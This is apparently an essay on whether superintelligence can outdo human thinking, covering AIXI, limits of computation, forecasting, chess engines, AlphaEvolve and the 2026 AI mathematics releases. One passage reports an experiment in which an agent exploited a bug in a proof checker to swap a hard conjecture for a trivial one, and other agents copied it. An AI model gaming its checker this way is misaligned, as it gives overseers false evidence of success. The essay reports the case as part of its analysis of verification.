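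### Gorillas and culture

Bostrom points out that gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends on us because human brains have some capabilities that theirs lack. *Superintelligence 8 Cognitive Superpowers*, another set of notes from the reading group on his book, reports that he traces human dominance to a slightly expanded set of cognitive functions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has criticised this claim. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is made of the same kinds of cells. If such a modest change separates an animal that fishes for termites with a stick from one that builds spacecraft, a further change might matter just as much.

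The usual reply is that most of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from culture. Someone who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't invent writing. Deutsch's account of prehistory supports this, since brains much like ours existed long before technology took off. He thinks our ancestors became able to copy complicated behaviour by working out the purpose of each part, which let each generation preserve what earlier ones knew. If that was a threshold, a species crosses it only once, so the gap between chimpanzees and people is no reason to expect another above us.

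But culture can't be the whole explanation. A few psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and the chimpanzees never learned to hold a conversation. Some difference between chimpanzee and human brains must matter, even if mainly because it lets people learn. Deutsch himself suspects that the difference is in programming. He thinks someone could in principle transfer a human mind into an ape's brain by making detailed changes to its neurons. Bostrom could answer that if a better program on much the same hardware made so much difference once, it might do so again.

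Patel raised the case of a cat that climbs on to a countertop and jumps at a door handle to open the door. The cat seems to make a guess and test it. If so, creativity comes in degrees, and people might have only a limited amount. Deutsch attributes such behaviour to very sophisticated genetic programs that can handle surroundings the animal has never seen. He says a wolf can chase a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest but can't tell a story about the chase. There has been only one transition from ape culture to human culture, so nobody can tell whether it was the last step of its kind.

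The comparison also tends to put all minds on one line, with mice near the bottom and Einstein near the top. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* examines this linear picture and quotes Bostrom's own remark that many animals and machines are already superhuman in narrow domains. Bats, for instance, navigate by sonar far better than people could. Ranking minds that are good at different things requires deciding how much each task counts.

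### A scale with a top

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among the authors of the Google DeepMind report on ASI, proposed a way to do this in 2007. An agent's intelligence, in their definition, is its average performance over every task that a computer could set:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent. An environment μ is a simulated world with a rule for giving rewards, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, scaled between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

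Hutter had already defined an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. AIXI treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about the world it is in, with a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses by weight.

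Suppose a lever has turned on a light all ten times it was pulled. The hypotheses "it always works" and "it works ten times and then stops" fit this evidence equally well. If their shortest programs are 10 and 20 bits long, AIXI assigns the simpler one 1,024 times the probability of the other and predicts that the light will come on again. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when what it might learn is likely to increase its later reward, and it stops exploring once it has learned enough, so it doesn't need a separate rule for curiosity.

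By this definition, intelligence is a continuum, and the human level has no special place in the formula. The continuum has a maximum, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. AIXI's prediction method uses data as efficiently as possible, in the sense that no other method makes fewer mistakes on average over all computable worlds. Genewein and colleagues use the measure informally to support the idea that ASI lies well above AGI on the same scale.

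None of this shows that a practical system can become much more capable. No computer, however large, could run AIXI. Programs can approximate it and do better with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily. There are 2ⁿ possible programs of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work of searching through all of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, such a search can handle programs about 3.3 bits longer each year.

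The average also covers every computable world, most of them nothing like ours, and the weights depend partly on the programming language used to measure K. A specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of problems. Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical support for current methods, since training a large model to predict text resembles a limited version of what AIXI does, but they describe the arguments as incomplete and inconclusive.

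Deutsch would reject this account of thinking. He argues that adjusting the weights of hypotheses can only choose among guesses somebody has already made, whereas science needs new ones. He also believes that a thinker must be able to change its goals as it learns, and AIXI's reward is fixed. AIXI avoids the need for new guesses by starting with every possible hypothesis, which is a large part of why nobody can run it. A real system has to find good hypotheses without listing them all, and we can't tell from the theory how much better than people such a system could become at this.

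### What no mind can do

Some problems would defeat any intelligence. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 60 cities there are nearly 10⁸⁰ routes, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. No known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists, although nobody has proved it. If a method takes twice as long for each extra city, a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more cities in the same time.

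Such limits often apply only to the worst cases. Programs have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of points, and proved that no shorter ones exist, using methods that rule out nearly all routes without examining them. A better mind might find more such methods. So even if a type of problem is hard in general, a particular useful problem of that type may still be within reach.

Logic sets a stricter limit. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a second program that feeds its own code to H and does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about it. Gödel's theorem sets a related limit on proof. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers ordinary arithmetic, and has proofs that a machine can check, then some statements can be neither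 proved nor refuted from those axioms. A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms, as people can, but those would also leave some statements undecided.

Chaos limits prediction even where the laws are known. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until it swamps the forecast. If errors double at a steady rate,

extra forecast time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

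If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate extend it by about 40. Once the original errors have grown large enough to make the forecast useless, extra thought doesn't help, so a genius would do no better than a competent forecaster with the same measurements.

Physics also limits computation, but the limit is far above what the brain does. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. On the roughly 20 watts that a brain uses, an ideal machine could erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, seven million times Epoch AI's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain. An operation may erase many bits, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves a lot of room for machines to compute more than the brain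 on the same power.

All these limits apply to people as well as machines, so they don't determine how far apart their abilities could be. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the limits rarely settle whether an ASI could accomplish a particular task, such as "curing" ageing.

### Are people already near the optimum?

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks humans are already close to the upper limit of intelligence. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". In his research he has defined it as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill at new tasks, and a ratio like that can't rise without limit. Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which hardly changes the ball once it is nearly round. He grants that smart individuals aren't quite at the bound and that machines will have more speed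 and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, similarly suggested that there may be no way to do much better than a fairly smart person on some questions, because the data contain only so much information. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who may seem superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, thinks that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts. In his view, this works very well in mathematics and programming, but in complex systems new facts have to come from contact with the world.

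The theory behind AIXI supports Chollet's claim that a bound exists, but not the claim that people are near it, because nobody can calculate a person's score or AIXI's. Chollet's ratio also isn't the same as intellectual productivity. Current models need far more text than people do to learn comparable skills, so they are probably worse than people by his measure, yet they have solved problems that people had left open for decades.

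Small improvements can also matter a great deal in long pieces of work. A reasoner who gets each step right 99 percent of the time can take about 10 steps before the chance of making a mistake reaches 10 percent. At 99.9 percent, it can take about 105 steps, and at 99.99 percent more than 1,000. A test of single steps would show almost no difference between these reasoners. The advantage shrinks if the weaker reasoner can find and fix its own errors, as good mathematicians do.

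### Chess, forecasts and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, think machines can far outperform people in relatively few real-world tasks, chess among them. In other tasks, they argue, much of the error can't be eliminated because the events are partly random, and people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

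Suppose each of many events has a 70 percent chance of happening, and a forecaster's error on each is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster says 70 percent every time and has an average error of 0.21. One who always says 60 percent has an average error of 0.22, only about 5 percent worse. No system, however intelligent, can get below 0.21 with the same information.

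Better information can reduce forecasting error. Someone who learned enough to sort the events into those with a 95 percent chance and those with a 5 percent chance would have an average error of less than 0.05. Error is irreducible only for a given body of evidence, and a machine might have more evidence if it read more local news than any human team could. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is most plausible where everyone has the same facts and the outcome depends on chance.

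Chess has no such randomness. Both players see the whole board and the rules never change, so every error is in principle avoidable. The best human players are rated around 2,850 and the strongest engines around 3,600, on scales that are only roughly comparable. A gap of 750 points means the human would score a little over one point in a hundred games. Generations of masters devoted their lives to chess and still fell far short of the engines, so long practice by talented people doesn't guarantee that they get close to the best possible performance.

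Chess engines, however, are specialists. Deutsch notes that every improvement in them since Turing's first design has come from focusing the search more narrowly on the moves most likely to win, and that the goal never changes. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that general models played chess almost at an amateur level, according to Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026). The engines therefore prove that thinking well above the human level is possible in one closed game, but not that a general system could reach that level in biology.

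An AI system has won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, tournaments in which people and programs predict current events. The win is part of the evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of forecasting, because it shows that AI can compete with skilled human forecasters on questions whose answers weren't known in advance. It is weaker evidence that AI can meaningfully outperform them, because an entrant can finish first through luck or a small advantage. In 50 independent questions like those in the example, the forecaster who always says 60 percent would beat the perfect one about one time in five. A single win also doesn't show how AI compares with a trained team using good tools, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Repeated wins over such teams by a wide margin would be strong evidence against their view.

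The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. If an experiment found that AI changes people's opinions much more than trained people do, that would suggest that humans aren't near the limit of persuasion. But it wouldn't refute the prediction, which is about persuading people against their own interests, because someone who changes an opinion may have good reason to.

A system can be very good at persuading people without being any better at finding out what is true, which is the intellectual work that matters for science.

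### Patterns without explanations

Smith's main answer to Chollet is that machines might make kinds of discoveries that people can't. Linguists looked for simple laws of language for decades with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith suggests that other parts of nature and society have "cloud laws", patterns that technology can use but that are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. His candidates include plasma, turbulence and the economy. Groups of people would have trouble finding such laws, because members have to make what they notice simple enough to tell each other.

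Human organisations can already do things that none of their members could explain. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. He says nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does it, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. An AI system that took in data from sensors throughout a factory might pick up such tricks much faster. It would need to process a lot of data quickly, but it wouldn't have to be smarter than an engineer.

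Deutsch's argument suggests instead that the diffuse pattern in a cloud law may be a sign that nobody has yet found the explanation. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions with systems of circles upon circles, and Newton later accounted for the motions with one short law of gravity. But a short law may not always exist. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The world is far more orderly than a random string, which is why science works, but some useful patterns in it may still take a million numbers to describe. A machine could hold such a pattern in memory and use it. A person could store the same numbers on a disk and check the predictions one by one, but would be in much the same position as somebody working out a token by hand.

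## Whether AI can produce new ideas

Deutsch isn't convinced that language models create explanations, and other critics think these models can only rearrange what people have already written. In 2026, AI systems produced what look like solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. These results don't settle whether AI can produce new ideas, because a system can solve an open problem with existing ideas and a lot of work.

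### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. Two of the three kinds of creativity she distinguishes are combinational and exploratory. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when somebody first compared the heart to a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules, as when a composer writes a new fugue.

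Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think of things they couldn't have thought of before. In 1865, the chemist August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had pictured carbon compounds as open chains, and no chain explained how benzene behaves. Once they accepted rings, they could explore a new class of molecules.

Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Only the second kind adds to what a field knows, and the two are easy to confuse when judging an AI system. OpenAI's staff confused them in 2025 when they presented GPT-5's "solutions" to Erdős problems as new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open"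 meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

### How search finds new moves and new programs

A program can find things that nobody taught it if it can try many possibilities and tell which are good. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way in 2017, without studying any human games. Its designers gave it the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats three steps:

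1. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, guided by the network.
2. It plays the moves that the search favours, for both sides, until the game ends.
3. It adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the choices the search made, and its predictions move towards the actual results.

During the search, AlphaZero follows the move with the highest value of

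Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c = 1 and N = 400. A popular move with P = 0.6, 300 tries and an average result of 0.10 gets a value of 0.14. An odd move with P = 0.02, one try and an average result of 0 gets 0.20, so AlphaZero tries it next. If that move keeps leading to good positions, the search returns to it more often, and the network learns to suggest it sooner.

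After nine hours of training and 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess engines. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar idea to computer programs. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly picks an earlier program from its database and asks a language model to change it. The evaluator scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve saves the best ones, along with some lower-scoring ones that work differently, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.

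Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as a system that finds solutions beyond its training data. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), another Google DeepMind system, which combines language models with the proof assistant Lean, solved nine Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years.

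In such a loop the language model doesn't have to be right often. If one proposal in 1,000 is an improvement, 3,000 proposals have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But the evaluator has to recognise the improvement. If it wrongly passes 1 percent of the bad proposals, about ten bad ones will get through for each good one, and the search will build on them.

Chess and matrix multiplication avoid this problem because a computer can check who has won or whether a multiplication method works. If the check has a flaw, a strong search is likely to find it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick was new and surprising but had no mathematical value, and other agents soon copied it.

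Both systems do what Boden calls exploration, since AlphaZero can't change the rules of chess and AlphaEvolve can't choose a more interesting score to optimize. But the space of possible programs is so large that exploring it could produce a method that transforms how people work in a field.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A move can be new without resting on a new idea. Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for ideas in AlphaZero by searching its network's internal activity for patterns that could explain why it chose one plan over another. They kept a pattern only if it was unusual in human games and if another network could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions.

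They then tested four leading grandmasters. Each solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles. There were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The patterns also had no names, and the players had to work out what the examples had in common.

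The result is still evidence that a machine can form useful concepts that were new to people and that at least some people can learn. It supports Deutsch's view that such concepts needn't be beyond human reach, though he might deny that AlphaZero had explained anything. But chess is an easy case, because people had already provided the board, the pieces and a perfect way to score games.

### The abstraction barrier

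Outside games, someone first has to work out the basic concepts. Physicists, for example, had to arrive at concepts such as force and energy before they could write equations about them. The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human concepts can't form new basic concepts themselves. Genewein and colleagues credit it to one of their co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that only an agent that experiences the physical world can link symbols to it in a new way. A language model learns from text in which people have already made such links, so on his view it could surpass people in speed and memory but couldn't add a basic concept of its own.

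Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to be able to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

Most people would probably agree, but no human has met the standard in this example either. Nobody in 1600 could have reached general relativity by thinking alone, because it depended on three centuries of new mathematics and measurements by many people. A fairer test would start from what Einstein knew. Demis Hassabis has suggested giving a system only the knowledge of 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

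Researchers have begun to build models that such a test would need. Ranke-4B, developed by a group that includes economists at the University of Zurich, has four billion weights and was trained only on old texts. The training text for one version ends in 1913. The group built it to help historians, and no model of this type is known to have derived relativity. If Ranke-4B failed to do so, that would be weak evidence for the barrier, because it learned from about 80 billion tokens, and a model with a trillion weights may need 250 times as many. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1914 to train a frontier model. Anyone running the test would also have to remove every preface and footnote added later, and word the question so that it didn't give away the answer.

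Smaller tests have looked at whether models can abstract at all. In *ConceptARC*, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to new grids. Each puzzle relies on a concept such as "above and below". *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) added 1,600 puzzles covering 16 concepts. Several open reasoning models did comparatively well on concepts that depend on position in the grid. But even the best model struggled to consistently solve every test grid in a puzzle, which suggests that it had often found a method that worked on some grids without grasping the rule.

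*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested abstraction in ten models with school mathematics problems and simple geometry, and concluded that the models hadn't really mastered it. The test supplied the variables, so the models had to find how they were related but never had to decide which quantities mattered. The abstraction barrier hypothesis concerns that decision, so even a perfect score wouldn't have refuted it.

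Lerchner's claim about experience is the hardest part of his argument to defend. Networks trained on photographs develop internal detectors for edges, textures and objects that nobody defined, whether or not the networks experience anything. He could reply that people chose the photographs and the training goal, but people also rely on outside help, since evolution shaped their senses and others invented their language. The weaker claim, that learning mostly from text makes new concepts harder to find, is much more plausible. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the barrier exists, and think that large groups of AIs might become superhuman even if it holds for each of them.

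### Seven hundred manuscripts in one evening

The strongest evidence that AI can produce something new comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results on long-standing problems. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September.

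On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that they cover 372 solved problems, or 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 that the company had posed. The average solution used as much computing as about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, with instructions to find a full solution even if the problem was open.

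IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function linked to the prime numbers all have a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript claims to show that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier results had ruled out only a region that keeps narrowing farther up the complex plane. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who did this would win an instant Fields Medal.

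Mathematicians soon found errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a wrong sign in a central argument, and it revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof in Lean.

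Sources differ on how much of the release Lean has verified. Hindustan Times counts 127 of the 372 problems, or 34 percent. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that 300 results have formal proofs. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42 percent. The two higher figures may count manuscripts instead of problems, since 300 of 722 manuscripts is also about 42 percent. On any count, more than half of the release lacks a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

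The release continued a series of large claims. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most researchers had assumed to be true. It also said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium Prize Problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept this 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it.

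If even half of these results hold up, the claim that language models can only repeat what people have written is no longer plausible. A system that echoed expert opinion would be unlikely to overturn a hypothesis that most experts believed. But it isn't yet clear which of Boden's kinds of creativity produced the results. A disproof may consist of one ingenious construction, which would count as exploration, and a proof may combine known methods from two fields. To find a transforming idea, mathematicians would have to pick out methods in the manuscripts that work elsewhere, and many of the manuscripts are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. OpenAI has published an account of the model's reasoning for only ten of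 the problems.

### Two problems out of 68

Companies choose which successes to announce, so their announcements give little idea of how often AI fails. Epoch AI tried to fix this with a set of Erdős problems on which it reports every attempt. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Erdős problems range from neglected ones that proved easy to ones central to whole areas of mathematics. Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the unsolved problems he considered important and difficult, and he picked 68 of about 650.

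Epoch AI ran five models once on each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per run. Only proofs or disproofs that passed a check in Lean counted. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, disproving one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proving another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more problems, for a total of five. It succeeded in all ten attempts at the original two problems and in four of ten attempts at the other three. It made 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems and solved none. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Repetition helped with a few problems near the limit of what the model could do, but not with most, which fits the earlier argument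 that running more copies can't make up for a missing idea.

Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. The proof that disproved the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the original could cite. OpenAI's success rate of 9 percent in October isn't comparable with Astra's 3 percent, because OpenAI used a different model, accepted informal proofs and chose its own problems. Still, both figures suggest that in 2026 AI could solve some important open problems but failed at most of those it tried.

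### New or borrowed

Even when a result is new, the main idea behind it may have come from a person. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group is right, Claude may have added only the last step, though that can still be valuable. To judge Claude's contribution, outsiders would need to see exactly what the group told Claude and how it responded.

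The Navier–Stokes proof, which built on a strategy developed in Madrid, also raised the question of whether OpenAI's systems think creatively or borrow ideas from mathematicians and then finish the job. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* attributes this question to The New York Times.

Human researchers often borrow ideas, so borrowing doesn't disprove creativity, but it does matter for predicting productivity. If AI mostly finishes what people have begun, its output will fall once it has used up the promising strategies people left unfinished. If it can also invent strategies, the supply needn't run out. The October release may help distinguish these cases, because mathematicians can compare each proof with the earlier literature on its problem.

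Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 research proposals written by AI and search for earlier work that used the same methods. The experts judged that 24 percent of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgement. Reviewers who weren't told to look for copying could easily have missed this, so ratings of novelty may overstate how original AI's ideas are.

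### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) compared AI's research ideas with those of experts. They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each, and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Other experts rated the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI proposals scored 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones. Reviewers thought the AI proposals were perhaps slightly less feasible.

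In a follow-up study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, randomly assigned each a human or an AI proposal, and paid them to carry it out. Each spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. When experts reviewed the papers, the scores for AI ideas had fallen much more than those for human ideas, including on novelty. The AI's lead disappeared, and human ideas scored higher on several measures. Reviewers could now see from the experiments whether a method worked, and an idea that had sounded original could turn out to be impractical or no better than a simple alternative.

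These experiments used a model from 2024, and current models may well do better. The method is still the right one, because a rating of a proposal measures how promising it sounds, and a model trained on human writing and human approval is likely to be good at writing proposals that sound promising.

A separate problem is that AI-generated ideas often repeat one another. In the first study, the researchers had Claude generate 4,000 ideas for each topic and found only about 200 that weren't duplicates. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), writers who could get story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike. AI can therefore help individuals while the group explores less. This matters most for transforming ideas, which often come from someone working on something everyone else ignores.

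### Solving problems and choosing them

People posed all of the mathematical problems above, including the Riemann hypothesis, the Erdős problems and the Navier–Stokes problem, long before any machine attempted them. Choosing a good problem is a different task from solving one, and some mathematicians consider it more important.

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a letter about AI companies' race to solve famous problems. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, the letter called the companies' goals and those of mathematicians "severely misaligned". The signatories regard solving problems as a way to reach understanding. Attempts at famous problems are useful because they tend to produce new methods, which others then simplify, teach and apply elsewhere. According to El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos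 advierten sobre los riesgos*, the signatories say that training people to find answers has also taught them to ask new questions, and they worry that AI supplies answers without this benefit. Twenty-eight medallists and more than 8,000 other mathematicians eventually signed the letter. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) similarly describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue.

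Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, argues that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't think either attitude is wrong. His group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs, but he admits that language models can now prove such theorems without those insights.

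The letter is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't claim that AI lacks ideas, but it is relevant to how much AI's proofs are worth. A proof that nobody understands can still be useful if it yields a faster algorithm or if other machines can build on it. But if its main value is in the methods people could learn from it, much of that value is lost until somebody extracts them.

Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model already writes some of the problems it solves. Infobae reports that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the suspicion is right, AI can write new questions that it is able to answer. It is harder to say whether they are good questions. Martin Hairer, a medallist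 who advises on such releases, told Hindustan Times that the importance of a problem depends on "the new avenues it opens up".

In November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra, which used about 400 million tokens. According to IO+, Chandrasekaran claims the theory gives finite answers to calculations that normally give infinite ones. Reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems caused by the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. Even if the theory holds up, it won't pass Altman's test, because a person chose the problem and the test also requires the model to explain why it chose to work on quantum gravity.

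### Algorithms that could change their own concepts

Developers can already make a program pose problems by having one model write them and another try to solve them. The writer gets the most reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. Genewein and colleagues list such loops as a possible source of new tests for AI. The loops produce problems of suitable difficulty, but those problems aren't necessarily important. For example, multiplying two 50-digit numbers without a calculator is difficult, but nobody learns anything from the answer.

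Scoring an idea's importance would require predicting what it will lead to, which can take a long time to become clear. Bernhard Riemann described curved spaces of any dimension in 1854, and Einstein used them for general relativity 61 years later. A training method that waited for such feedback would rarely get any. Developers could train a model to predict which ideas experts will later use, but it would learn the experts' tastes and might reject the ideas that transform a field. They could also reward ideas that help solve other problems whose solutions a computer can check, which would give faster feedback in mathematics and programming than elsewhere.

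A more creative algorithm would also need to add concepts to its own vocabulary. One way to decide whether a new concept is worth keeping is to ask whether it makes everything else shorter:

gain = k × s − d

Here d is the length of the concept's definition, s is the length it saves each time the program uses it, and k is the number of uses. A definition of 200 symbols that saves 30 symbols per use makes the whole program shorter once it is used seven times. DreamCoder, a program that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, works roughly this way. It solves a set of small programming tasks, finds pieces of code that recur in its solutions and turns them into new named functions. Then it searches again using these functions, which make some solutions short enough to find that were previously too long.

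DreamCoder builds all its new concepts from ones it already had, and its tasks are tiny. To form new concepts in science, a system would have to find them in raw measurements, without being told in advance which quantities matter. It would also have to retain them. Current models have fixed weights, so they can do this only through notes or further training. Finally, the system would need enough variety among its copies for some to pursue an idea that the others rate as unpromising.

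A new concept that describes the existing data more simply may still be wrong. Ancient astronomers could always add another circle to fit the planets' motions, and a fast machine could add circles much more quickly. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that a system that forms new physical concepts would have to test them against the world, and that it could run those tests only as fast as chemical reactions run or organisms grow.

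## Checking what AI produces

A system that tries thousands of ideas will get most of them wrong. One correct proof among 99 wrong ones doesn't help a mathematician who can't tell which it is, and a wrong result mistaken for a correct one wastes the time of everyone who builds on it. AI output adds to knowledge only once a person or a program can tell which results are correct. The faster AI produces answers, the more its contribution depends on how quickly and reliably people or programs can check them.

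### How errors add up

Suppose a derivation has 100 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole derivation is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If the system checks each step as it goes, and catches and repairs nine errors in ten, each step becomes 99.9 percent reliable and the chance that the whole derivation is right rises to 90 percent.

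A check on finished answers has to be stricter than one might expect. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts at hard problems and 1 percent of them are right. The checker accepts all 100 right answers, but it also passes some of the 9,900 wrong ones:

| Share of wrong answers the checker passes | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 495 | 17 percent |
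| 1 percent | 99 | 50 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | 91 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | 99 percent |

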